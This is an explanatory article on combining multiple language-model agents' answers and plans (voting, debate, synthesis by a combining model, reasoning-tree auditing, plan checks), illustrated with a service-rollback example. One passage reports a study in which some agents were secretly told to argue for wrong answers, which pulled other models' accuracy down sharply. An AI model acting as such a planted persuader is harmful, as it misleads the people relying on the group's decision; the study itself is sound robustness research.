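*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that meets these assumptions unusually well. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

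Each agent made a single move. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) calls this approach atomic decomposition and notes that it stops errors from building up in a long record of earlier reasoning.

Instead of a fixed number of votes, Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling until one response was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single alternative, the winner is right with probability

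1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For the 20-step plan, with p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, this gives an accuracy of 99.99% per step and 99.7% for the whole plan. It takes about 3.3 votes per step on average, so it is slightly more accurate than seven fixed votes with less than half as many votes. Most steps are easy and end after three votes, and only the steps where the agents disagree need more.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, and a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger. Giving each agent a longer block of moves is much less efficient, because two blocks count as agreeing only if they match exactly. At 95% accuracy per step, the paper's formula implies that voting on blocks of 20 moves takes about 2.7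 times as much computation as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 200 takes about 27,000 times as much.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It discarded any response that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Errors were nearly independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never erred on the same one. But in the full experiment, a few positions were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a position were also both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding suspicious responses reduced these double errors.

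Meyerson and colleagues point out that a short ordinary program can solve this puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably models carry out a long task. More important for combining plans, they gave every agent the strategy in advance, so voting prevented mistakes in carrying it out but was not used to choose a strategy. They leave the problem of choosing one, which they call "insight", to future work.

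### Step votes on real tasks

Results are weaker when nobody supplies the strategy. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on website tasks, with a vote before every click or text entry. The tasks came from WebArena-Lite, where runs take about 8 to 12 steps, and Online-Mind2Web, where they average 17.

| Votes per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
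|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Lee and colleagues think voting hurt on the longer tasks because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote. They had already used a model to merge such actions, but told it to keep them separate when in doubt. On a third set of tasks, merging raised the success rate with eight votes from 83.3% to 84.5%. With 16 votes, the rate after merging was only 82.1%, below the 83.3% of a single run. So vote splitting may not be the whole explanation. At some steps the model's most likely action may be wrong, and then more votes make that action more likely to win, as in the jury theorem when each voter is right less than half the time.

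Calling the same model a second time to choose among the candidate actions raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the choice sometimes went against a nearly unanimous vote, and success was less common on tasks where this happened (35.0% versus 46.9%). Lee and colleagues therefore made the second call only when the vote was close or scattered. Success rates were then 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, although they picked the best cutoff after seeing the results. The average across all the cutoffs they tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

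Sethi's TrACE method uses disagreement to decide how many votes to collect. It samples the next action twice and carries it out if the two samples match. If they don't, it samples one more at a time until at least 75% agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight samples. If the first two differ, reaching 75% takes at least four samples, since two out of three is only 67%.

TrACE matched the accuracy of fixed voting with 33% to 65% fewer calls to the model, both on the school math problems and on 30 household tasks in a text game, such as finding an object and putting it in the fridge. But voting had no benefit on the household tasks, where every method, including a single run, succeeded 36.7% of the time. The single run needed about 6 calls per task, compared with 15 or 16 for TrACE and 25 or 47 for fixed voting. Sethi used one small model and suggests that it couldn't plan these tasks however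 often it tried.

### When step votes mix two strategies

Step votes can also combine parts of different strategies. Suppose that the old release stores customer records in a different format from the new one:

- Rollback: convert the records to the old format, then install the old release.
- Repair: leave the records alone, then patch the new release.

If each of the seven agents writes one plan and keeps to it, the larger group wins the vote on both steps. But if a system starts new runs for each step, the majority may change between steps. Four of seven runs might vote to convert the records, and four of the next seven might vote to patch the new release, which can't read the converted records. Each vote is reasonable under one of the strategies, but together they produce another infeasible majority.

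Suppose the two strategies differ at three steps, and each run chooses the rollback with probability 0.6, independently at every step. With seven runs, the majority vote selects the rollback at a given step with probability 0.71. All three steps come from the same strategy with probability 0.71³ + 0.29³ ≈ 0.38, so step-by-step voting mixes the strategies 62% of the time, while a single vote between complete plans never does.

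Re-planning after each step reduces the problem. The system carries out the winning first step, shows every run the new state and the actions so far, and asks for a new plan. Once the records are in the old format, a repair would have to start by converting them back. Most runs should therefore continue with the rollback, even those that would have chosen a repair at the start. Lee and colleagues' web agents choose their actions this way, based on the current page and a record of earlier steps.

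Re-planning doesn't help if the step can't be undone. If the conversion deletes data, one 4 to 3 vote commits the owners to the rollback. The group may also repeatedly convert the records and then convert them back. Lee and colleagues' system checks for repeated actions that have no effect, but it could miss this loop because every step changes something.

Voting on the first step can also favor an unpopular strategy. Suppose three agents want a rollback and would all begin by converting the records. The other four want a repair, but two would begin by reading the error logs and two by testing the release on a spare server. The conversion wins by 3 to 2 to 2, although most agents want a repair. Re-planning then makes things worse, because the rollback looks like the natural choice once the records have been converted.

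As with numerical settings, it is safer to choose the strategy first and use step votes only to carry it out. In the million-step experiment, the researchers had in effect chosen the strategy themselves. For the web service, the owners would first decide between rollback and repair, then let the agents vote on each command and re-plan whenever a result is unexpected. If the records don't convert cleanly, the agents should return to the choice of strategy, because voting on the next command can't fix a strategy that no longer works.

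## Letting the agents debate before deciding

In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own before the final decision. A vote alone can only choose among plans the agents have already proposed, and an agent that favors repairing a database may never learn that another agent restored a copy of it and found every record intact.

### The basic protocol

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023. It works as follows:

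1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to treat them as advice, and answers again.
3. The agents repeat this for a set number of rounds, typically two or three.
4. A majority vote on the last answers decides.

If seven agents all read each other's answers, each round of debate involves 42 readings, and this number grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Some versions reduce the computation by having each agent read only a few neighbors' answers.

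In principle, debate before a vote can produce new plans, correct mistakes and spread information. If one agent wants to roll back and another warns that this would lose today's records, a third may suggest exporting those records first, which no agent had proposed. An agent that misread a timestamp in the logs may notice its mistake. If only one agent opened the backup report, it can share the contents with the other six.

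### Why expected belief can stay level

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that we shouldn't expect debate among copies of one model to make them more accurate. They describe an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. An agent with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

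Suppose seven agents all start with weights of 6 and 4. On average, 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 of them answer correctly, so the expected belief after one round is (6 + 4.2) / (10 + 7) = 0.6, the same as before. If six happen to be right, the belief rises to 12/17, or 0.71. If only two are right, it falls to 8/17, or 0.47. In general, an agent with total weight S and belief p that reads n answers has an expected new belief of

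(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

Such a quantity is a martingale, which means that it moves up and down but its expected next value always equals its current value.

The formula uses the same p for an agent and the agents it reads, which assumes that the agent's belief in the correct answer equals their average belief. This symmetry assumption holds for copies of one model that all read each other, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. It can fail if each agent reads only its neighbors, though Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed nearly level in that case too. The formula also assumes that a correct answer with a careful argument adds as much weight as a wrong answer with a poor one.

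Even when the agents' belief stays level, debate changes the vote, because agents that have read the same answers no longer err independently. In the example, a majority vote is right with probability 0.710 before the debate and 0.697 after one round.

### Debate and voting in experiments

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school math, medicine, logic, common sense and similar subjects. Each group had five copies of one model. The table gives the average accuracy:

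| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| two rounds, all read all | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| five rounds, all read all | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone did best for both models. For Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from the two sets of math problems. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. For Llama, voting still led by 1.4 points on those five sets. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within two points of each other on all four sets tested.

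Whether debate beats voting can depend on how a program extracts the agents' final answers. On school math, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues used an extraction method from earlier work. When they told every agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate may therefore have come from tidier formatting.

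The level-belief model fits most but not all of the data. Across five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy barely changed on four of the seven sets, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single agent working alone scored 81%, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round, so reading the other answers seems to have lowered their accuracy substantially.

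Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate toward correct answers. When they froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds, but this method requires knowing the correct answer. In a version that doesn't, agents keep an answer if it matches the previous round's majority. This version reached 76.3% after two rounds, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

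### What changes if agents weigh the arguments

Several replies accept the mathematics but drop one of its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the mathematics with a 2025 model by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer which underlying explanation would make all the responses likely, rather than only counting answers. One strong proposal can therefore spread through the group.

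For example, suppose six agents each give a vague answer that is 1.2 times as likely if a cable is broken as if the new release caused the fault. A seventh quotes a log entry that is ten times as likely if the release caused it. Starting from even odds, the odds that the release caused the fault are 10 / 1.2⁶, or about 3.3 to 1, even though six of the seven agents favor the cable explanation. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one initial response fits the truth better than any alternative. Without that assumption, a convincing but false log entry could spread in the same way.

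Yoa and colleagues drop the symmetry assumption by making one agent the leader. The leader answers alone and consults other agents, one at a time, only if the word probabilities in its answer suggest uncertainty. This method used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent and performed about as well as multi-agent methods. However, it can't correct a wrong answer that the leader gives with high confidence, because the leader then consults no other agent.

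In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each answer by the confidence its agent reports, from 0 to 10, instead of weighting all answers equally. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, and the average confidence is 8 for correct answers and 5 for wrong ones. The correct answer then gets 0.6 × 8 / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5), or about 71%, of the new weight, so belief in it tends to rise. If agents were more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones, belief in the correct answer would tend to fall.

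Language models often report high confidence when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use the confidence other agents reported. Debate then beat a plain vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points and never by more than about six. Some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from sharing confidence.

They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers by sampling ten and keeping the five with the most distinct conclusions. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91% for one model and from 74% to 90% for the other. The method doesn't change how agents update their beliefs. On a broad test of general knowledge, the method alone scored about two points lower than a plain vote for each model. One likely reason is that it discards duplicates. If seven of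 ten answers are correct and the other three are all different, at most two of the five kept are correct.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that agents learn only from how many others gave each answer. In its model, an agent also adds weight based on its own critique of what it read. Expected belief in the correct answer rises if the critique gives that answer more weight than the agent's current belief would. The gains shrink because each round adds the same amount of weight to a growing total. In the seven-agent example, a critique might add 3 units per round and give the correct answer 0.6 units more than the current belief would. If that advantage stayed constant, belief would rise by 0.03 in the first round, 0.02 in the second and 0.015 in the third.

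To teach this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model answer a math problem several times, showed it two conflicting solutions, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after one round of debate. With debate training, they scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debate. On most of the tests, accuracy peaked after a few rounds and then declined. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shrinking gains and to agents becoming more alike as they read the same texts.

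### Recovered answers and damaged ones

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offer a way to count what a debate gains and loses. Before the debate, every question falls into one of three groups: the majority is right, only a minority is right, or nobody is right. The gain over voting is then

(share with only a minority right × fraction recovered) + (share with nobody right × fraction newly solved) − (share with the majority right × fraction damaged)

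Suppose a vote would be right on 70 of 100 tasks, only a minority of agents is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. If debate leads to the correct answer in 40% of the minority cases and 10% of the cases where no agent was right, but overturns 5% of the majority's correct answers, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 tasks. If it overturns 15% instead, there is a net loss of 3 tasks. This calculation is true by definition, but it shows that debate can help only if an agent already has a correct proposal or the discussion produces one.

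Zhao and colleagues found that groups of four agents did better with discussion. In one comparison, a final judging step raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5% when it read the agents' initial answers, and to about 78.4% when it read their answers after two or three rounds of debate. The benefit also depends on the model. In the same kind of debate, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while Qwen3-4B gained consistently.

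Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to reasoning or only to numbers by removing the stated answers from correct and incorrect arguments of equal length. The correct arguments moved the models further toward the correct answer, which contradicts the assumption that agents treat true and false answers alike. But this effect does not guarantee that debate will improve results. On one set of math problems, a minority had the correct answer in 3% to 6% of cases, yet all four groups did worse after debating.

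Debate also reduces the range of answers left to choose from. In one group, at least one agent had the correct answer to 84.0% of questions before the debate, while the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The vote had improved by four points, but no agent had the correct answer to any of the remaining questions.

### Seven ways to end a discussion

Agents can end a discussion by voting or by continuing until enough of them agree on one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of consensus, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Depending on the voting rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, distributed 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked. Consensus required more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents to agree.

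| Test | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| general knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| specialized science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| questions with several steps (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The averages exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved everything. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, where it scored 13.2 points higher on average. But almost all of that advantage comes from the reading test and the murder mysteries. Consensus did better on reading questions that had no answer in the text, which suggests it may help agents recognize when they should not answer.

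The comparison doesn't fully isolate the decision rule, because agents discussed for three rounds before voting, while groups seeking consensus stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. In a separate test on StrategyQA with one to ten rounds before the vote, accuracy declined slightly as discussions got longer, apart from a jump at ten rounds. Adding agents improved accuracy slightly.

Kaesberg's earlier master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), also tested a single judge agent that picks the answer. Judges and votes did better on logical tasks, while consensus did better on knowledge tasks. Longer discussions also hurt performance in this study.

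How the discussion starts may matter as much as how it ends. By default, one agent wrote a draft and the others mostly polished it. When every agent wrote its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points. When agents then saw only each other's latest solutions and did not discuss them, accuracy was 7.4 points higher than with ordinary discussion followed by a vote. Letting agents share their reasoning but not their conclusions lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

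### What a discussion can lose

*The Deliberative Illusion*, the study in which lost facts led to wrong final judgments, also tracked when facts disappeared. Its researchers split the background of 710 personal moral conflicts and 1,044 news issues into short facts and marked those that could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting opinion. For the news issues, with every agent reading every other, the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's message was:

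| Model | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92% | 72% |

When a fact drops out of the messages, one agent may still have it in its instructions, but the other agents and the owners can no longer see it. The agents also agreed more as facts disappeared, and their final opinions stayed close to the underlying model's default views. Their agreement may therefore reflect those defaults more than the evidence.

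*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of debate, in which two AI debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer didn't help them. Results were mixed for AI judges less capable than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

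Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, which is closer to a debate among agents. On panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs, even when the correct minority was more confident. On diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

### From answers to plans

These experiments mostly use questions with one correct answer, and none has agents debate a plan that somebody then carries out. The closest is a small test by Choi and colleagues, in which agents debated summaries of 30 news articles. The best summary's word overlap with a reference text hardly changed over three rounds. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a plan works, so this result is weak evidence about whether debate improves repair plans.

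The level-belief argument could extend to plans if agents respond to how many proposals resemble each other, as Choi and colleagues suggest. But agents debating plans can also combine compatible steps, add a missing backup or run a command to settle a factual dispute. They may also drop a condition, such as "only if the backup is complete", while still agreeing on the rollback.

Debate also doesn't settle whether the owners should ask the agents about the action or the reasons for it. If each of the seven agents moves toward the majority view, discussing the rollback strengthens the majority against it, while discussing the premises strengthens the majorities that accept the reasons for it.

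A cautious procedure is to collect complete proposals and premise votes before any discussion, then allow one or two rounds of debate. The owners should keep the original proposals as candidates in the final vote and give every agent the full list of facts in each round, so that no original proposal or fact gets lost. An agent that changes its mind should name the fact or error that persuaded it.

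The owners can also test debate on past incidents where they know which plan worked. They can count how often debate leads the agents to adopt a good plan that only a minority proposed, find a good plan that none of them proposed, or abandon a good plan that the majority proposed. If debate loses more good plans than it gains, the owners should use a vote on the agents' first proposals instead.

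## Having one model combine the proposals

In a debate, every agent reads every other agent's proposal. It takes less reading to have a single model go through all the proposals once and produce the final plan, a method called synthesis. Suppose Agent 1 proposes a backup and a rollback, Agent 2 proposes a rollback and a notice to customers, and Agent 3 proposes to wait, because it saw in the logs that last night's backup failed. The combining model could do one of three jobs:

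- **Selecting** returns one proposal unchanged, such as Agent 1's. Unlike a vote, it can favor a plan that only one agent supports if that agent has the best reasons.
- **Merging** joins parts of several proposals, for example "back up, roll back, notify customers". No agent proposed this plan, so nobody could have voted for it.
- **Rewriting** produces a new plan after reading everything. The model could use Agent 3's discovery to add a step that nobody suggested, such as finding out why the backup failed before making another.

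Selecting one plan, such as the medoid, has the advantage that a single agent designed it as a whole. Merging can join steps that don't fit together, and rewriting can add steps or facts that appear in no proposal. *MAVEN* (2026) instructs its merging model to identify what all drafts agree on, where they contradict each other, and what useful information appears in only one. The model may then either describe a contradiction or take the side with stronger evidence. Describing it is fine in a report, but if proposals disagree about a rollback, for example, the final plan has to either include it or leave it out.

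All three jobs add a single point of failure. In a vote among seven agents on a yes-or-no question, one faulty agent changes the result only if the other six split evenly. A faulty combining model can ruin the plan even if all seven proposals are good. *The Aggregation Problem*, an online guide, compares a model that picks the best answer to the dictator in Arrow's theorem. The comparison is loose, because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters.

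### Selecting versus merging

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compares the results of three-model teams with single answers from Claude Opus on 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to ethics and fiction. In the table, 0.5 means that the judges liked both equally.

| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| different models, judges select | 0.81 | 0.61 |
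| different models, agents vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| different models, one model merges | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| three copies of Opus, judges select | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Selection led merging by 0.63 with the original judges, but they had also selected the winning proposals, which probably inflated that lead. With independent judges, the lead shrank to 0.30, though selection still came first and merging last. Claude Sonnet did the merging and is less capable than Opus, which it was competing with, so some of the gap may reflect Sonnet's own writing.

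Maryanskyy and colleagues also model how good a selector has to be. Let M be the average quality of the proposals, O the average quality of the best one in each set, and μ the quality of the best model working alone. A selector's score s is 0 if it does no better than picking at random and 1 if it always finds the best proposal. A mixed team beats the best single model only if

s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

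If the proposals average 6 points, the best proposal in each set averages 9, and the best model averages 7.5, the selector must score above 0.5 to do better than using that model alone.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* reached the opposite conclusion about merging. Its tasks involve long searches of the web, in which each run may find only part of the evidence. The combining model, AggAgent, starts with a list of eight runs and their lengths. It can fetch their final answers, search a run's record for keywords, and read any range of steps, so it can open the records where the answers conflict. The table shows average scores on six sets of tasks:

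| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| select the run that reports the highest confidence | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| merge the final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| merge summaries of the runs | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Summaries can leave out important information. On hard medical questions, GLM scored 8.7 with one run, 7.4 when merging summaries, and 28.0 with AggAgent. Summaries also added 41% to the cost of the eight runs, while AggAgent added 5.7%.

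The selection method in this table is weak because it relies on each run's own confidence, so the result doesn't show that merging beats a good judge. The two studies also differ in what makes a good result. Blending three complete essays can spoil the best one, but when each of three searches is partial, combining them can complete the evidence. A repair plan resembles both cases, because the facts may be scattered across agents but the steps have to work together. It therefore seems sensible to merge the agents' findings first and then use them to select a plan.

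### Correcting a unanimous mistake

A combining model can find a correct answer that a vote would reject. *PoTRE* (2026) looked at tasks where one of four agents was right but a wrong answer had more votes. Its combining model found the right answer in 22% to 41% of these cases, depending on the prompt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a combining model on a balanced mix of hard cases, where only a minority was right, and easy cases, where the majority was right.

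Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that a model can recover the right answer even when every agent gives the same wrong one. They reword a question in several ways without changing its meaning and give each version to the same model, so that the lines of reasoning differ. A combining model then reads the full reasoning for every version and writes an answer, even if all the earlier answers match.

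Having one model combine the proposals can work because agents that reach the same wrong conclusion may have made different mistakes. Suppose three agents vote unanimously against the rollback. Two blame the release but assume that the old version can't read the current records. The third blames a cable, but has tested the old version and found that it can read them. A model that reads the reasoning can combine the first two agents' evidence about the release with the third's test, and conclude that the owners should roll back. Premise voting would fail here because the two agents that didn't run the test would outvote the one that did.

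The method scored 91.1% on 90 competition math problems, 86.5% on 296 reasoning puzzles, 73.2% on 198 graduate-level science questions and 62.6% on 171 hard programming tasks. Fadnavis and colleagues report that it did better than pools of different models and that helpful corrections consistently outweighed harmful ones.

As with debate, the model can cancel its gains by spoiling correct answers. Suppose the agents agree on 80 tasks and are right on 76. If the model corrects two of the four mistakes but spoils two of the 76 correct answers (2.6%), the total number of correct answers stays the same. Fadnavis and colleagues include a safeguard for the majority's answer and prove that it prevents a decline. Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why such safeguards are hard to build. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing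 which answers were right.

### Comparing evidence where the reasoning splits

AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, gives the combining model a narrower job. It works as follows:

1. Split each agent's reasoning into short steps, each with one claim or calculation.
2. Build a tree by adding one agent's steps at a time. If a step closely resembles an existing one at that point, judged by embeddings, join them. Otherwise, start a new branch.
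3. Find the first point where the branches part. Give a model, the auditor, the shared steps that lead there and the next few steps of each branch.
4. Have the auditor pick the better branch by checking its facts, logic, assumptions and respect for the task's constraints.
5. Continue along that branch to the next split, until one answer remains. The system can also keep several branches alive and compare their answers at the end.

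For the web service, the shared steps might end with "errors began at 02:10". One branch continues with "the release went live at 02:05" and the other with "a cable failed at 02:30". The auditor can reject the second branch without reading either plan to the end, because the cable failed after the errors began.

The researchers also trained the auditor on splits where they knew which branch led to the right answer, so that it would rely less on how many agents supported each branch. AgentAuditor scored an average of 59.5% across four sets of questions and four ways of organizing the agents, compared with 56.3% for majority voting and 55.8% for a model that judged the agents' full responses. AgentAuditor processed 973 tokens per question, while the judging model processed 1,762.

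A separate comparison shows how often each method rescues right answers and how often it spoils them:

| Method | School math: minority right, rescued | School math: majority right, spoiled | Competition math: rescued | Competition math: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judging model | 6.7% | 10.4% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| model that solves the problem again | 34.7% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 25.0% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 2.7% | 81.8% | 8.3% |

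On school math, the judging model does better than a vote only if a minority is right on more than 1.5 times as many questions as the majority, which is unlikely. AgentAuditor does better than a vote if a minority is right on just over 4 or so questions for every 100 where the majority is right. The competition figures may come from very few problems, since the spoiled percentages match 1, 2 and 3 out of 12.

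The gains shrink with better agents. On school math, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points for a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for a stronger Qwen model. It also can't help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning or no agent reaches the right answer. The tree compares steps in order, which is another weakness for plans. Two agents that check the same facts in a different order start on separate branches, even though they don't disagree.

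### Counting support for each step

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead of a tree, so the order in which an agent mentions its premises matters less. The method starts with 12 reasoning texts from four models. Another model breaks each text into steps and links every step to its premises. The system then merges equivalent steps across the texts, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to confirm them.

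Each step gets a weight. For a starting fact, it is the share of texts that state it. For any other step c, it is

W(c) = α(c) × (average weight of its premises)

where α(c) is the share of texts that contain the step. If different texts support a step with different sets of premises, the formula uses the set with the highest average. The answer with the highest weight wins.

Applied to the seven agents, the rule can go either way. Five of seven accept each premise, so p and q each have a weight of 5/7 if they count as starting facts. Three agents conclude "roll back" and give it as their answer. The graph treats the conclusion and the answer as separate steps, so their share of 3/7 counts twice, and the rollback's weight is 3/7 × 3/7 × 5/7 ≈ 0.131. The weight for not rolling back depends on which premises the extracting model lists for the four opponents:

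| Premises listed for the opponents | Roll back | Do not roll back |
|---|---|---|
| only the belief that rules out the rollback | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| their beliefs about both p and q | 0.131 | 0.163 |

The premise-based procedure doesn't have this problem, because the owners choose the premises and the action follows from them by a fixed rule. *Reasoning Consensus* has no such rule. It counts support for the reasons and the action together, and what it counts as a reason depends on the model that extracts the reasons.

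The method doesn't guarantee that the merged steps support the chosen answer. Parulekar and colleagues describe the weights as corroboration rather than verification, since a mistake that several models share also gains weight. The explanation can also combine steps from different agents into an argument that no agent made. People who checked a sample of extracted steps found 64% fully grounded in the original text, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported. They agreed with 83% of the mergers they checked.

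The method answered 69.4% of questions from seven tests correctly, compared with 69.0% for majority voting and 69.5% and 70.3% for two methods in which the models read each other's answers. It used about four times as many tokens as voting. It helped most when the vote was tied, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. When a weaker model did the extracting, the method was slightly less accurate than voting.

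The main benefit is that people can inspect the resulting graph. In one tax question, the vote split 6 to 6, and the graph showed that the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation found in only two texts. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 students to find the central step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. The students were about as accurate with the graphs (82%) as with the raw texts (82%) or a debate transcript (79%), but they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs, compared with 5.1 with the texts and 4.4 with the transcript. The owners of a failing service could benefit more from finding the disputed step sooner than from one more percentage point of accuracy.

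### What sways a combining model

*The Aggregation Problem* lists three common biases in judging models, which tend to favor answers that appear in certain positions in the list, that are longer, or that they wrote themselves. Judges can also differ widely. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment, one judge preferred the mixed team's selected answers 96% of the time and another 60%, and the three judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

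In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested models that read five other agents' answers and arguments before deciding. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such agents, but accuracy fell sharply once three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, one model's accuracy fell below 10%. So a model meant to combine proposals by weighing their reasons may instead follow the majority.

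A minority can also have too much influence. A single wrong agent did more damage when it wrote a longer argument, and appeals to expertise or formal-sounding logic sometimes made wrong agents more persuasive. On several tasks, other Qwen models misled a Qwen model more than GPT-4o did. The models in these tests were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

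The owners can reduce these effects by removing the agents' names, putting all proposals in the same short format, and running the combining model several times with the proposals in different orders. If the chosen plan changes with the order, the model has no stable preference. They should also remove repeated arguments, so that an agent can't gain influence by repeating a claim.

Merging can also lose conditions that only one agent stated. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), one of three agents specified that a company must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merged plan covered the servers and the data pipeline in detail but left out both requirements. In another example, the merged configuration omitted a rule about approved software sources that one agent had labeled a critical security constraint. Someone who hasn't read the original proposals wouldn't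 see that either plan is incomplete.

### Checking the combined plan

A plan that has passed a test can be selected without retesting, but if a model changes the plan, the test result no longer applies. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lets a judging model combine the correct parts of several flawed solutions to a grid puzzle. The judge draws the new grid directly instead of writing a program that produces it, so it can introduce small errors that the system can't catch by running code. In Moghe and Chin's system, the model that combines several agents' descriptions of the pattern writes a program, which the system can run to check the result.

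For a plan, the simplest check is to test each step's preconditions, the facts that must hold before the step can run. A program starts from the current state, checks the first step, updates the state and moves on. Suppose one agent wants to stop the database and copy its files, and another wants to export the records while it is running. A careless merger might produce this plan:

| Step | Precondition | Result of the check |
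|---|---|---|
| stop the database | none | passes |
| export the records | the database is running | fails |
| install the old release | a copy of the records exists | fails |

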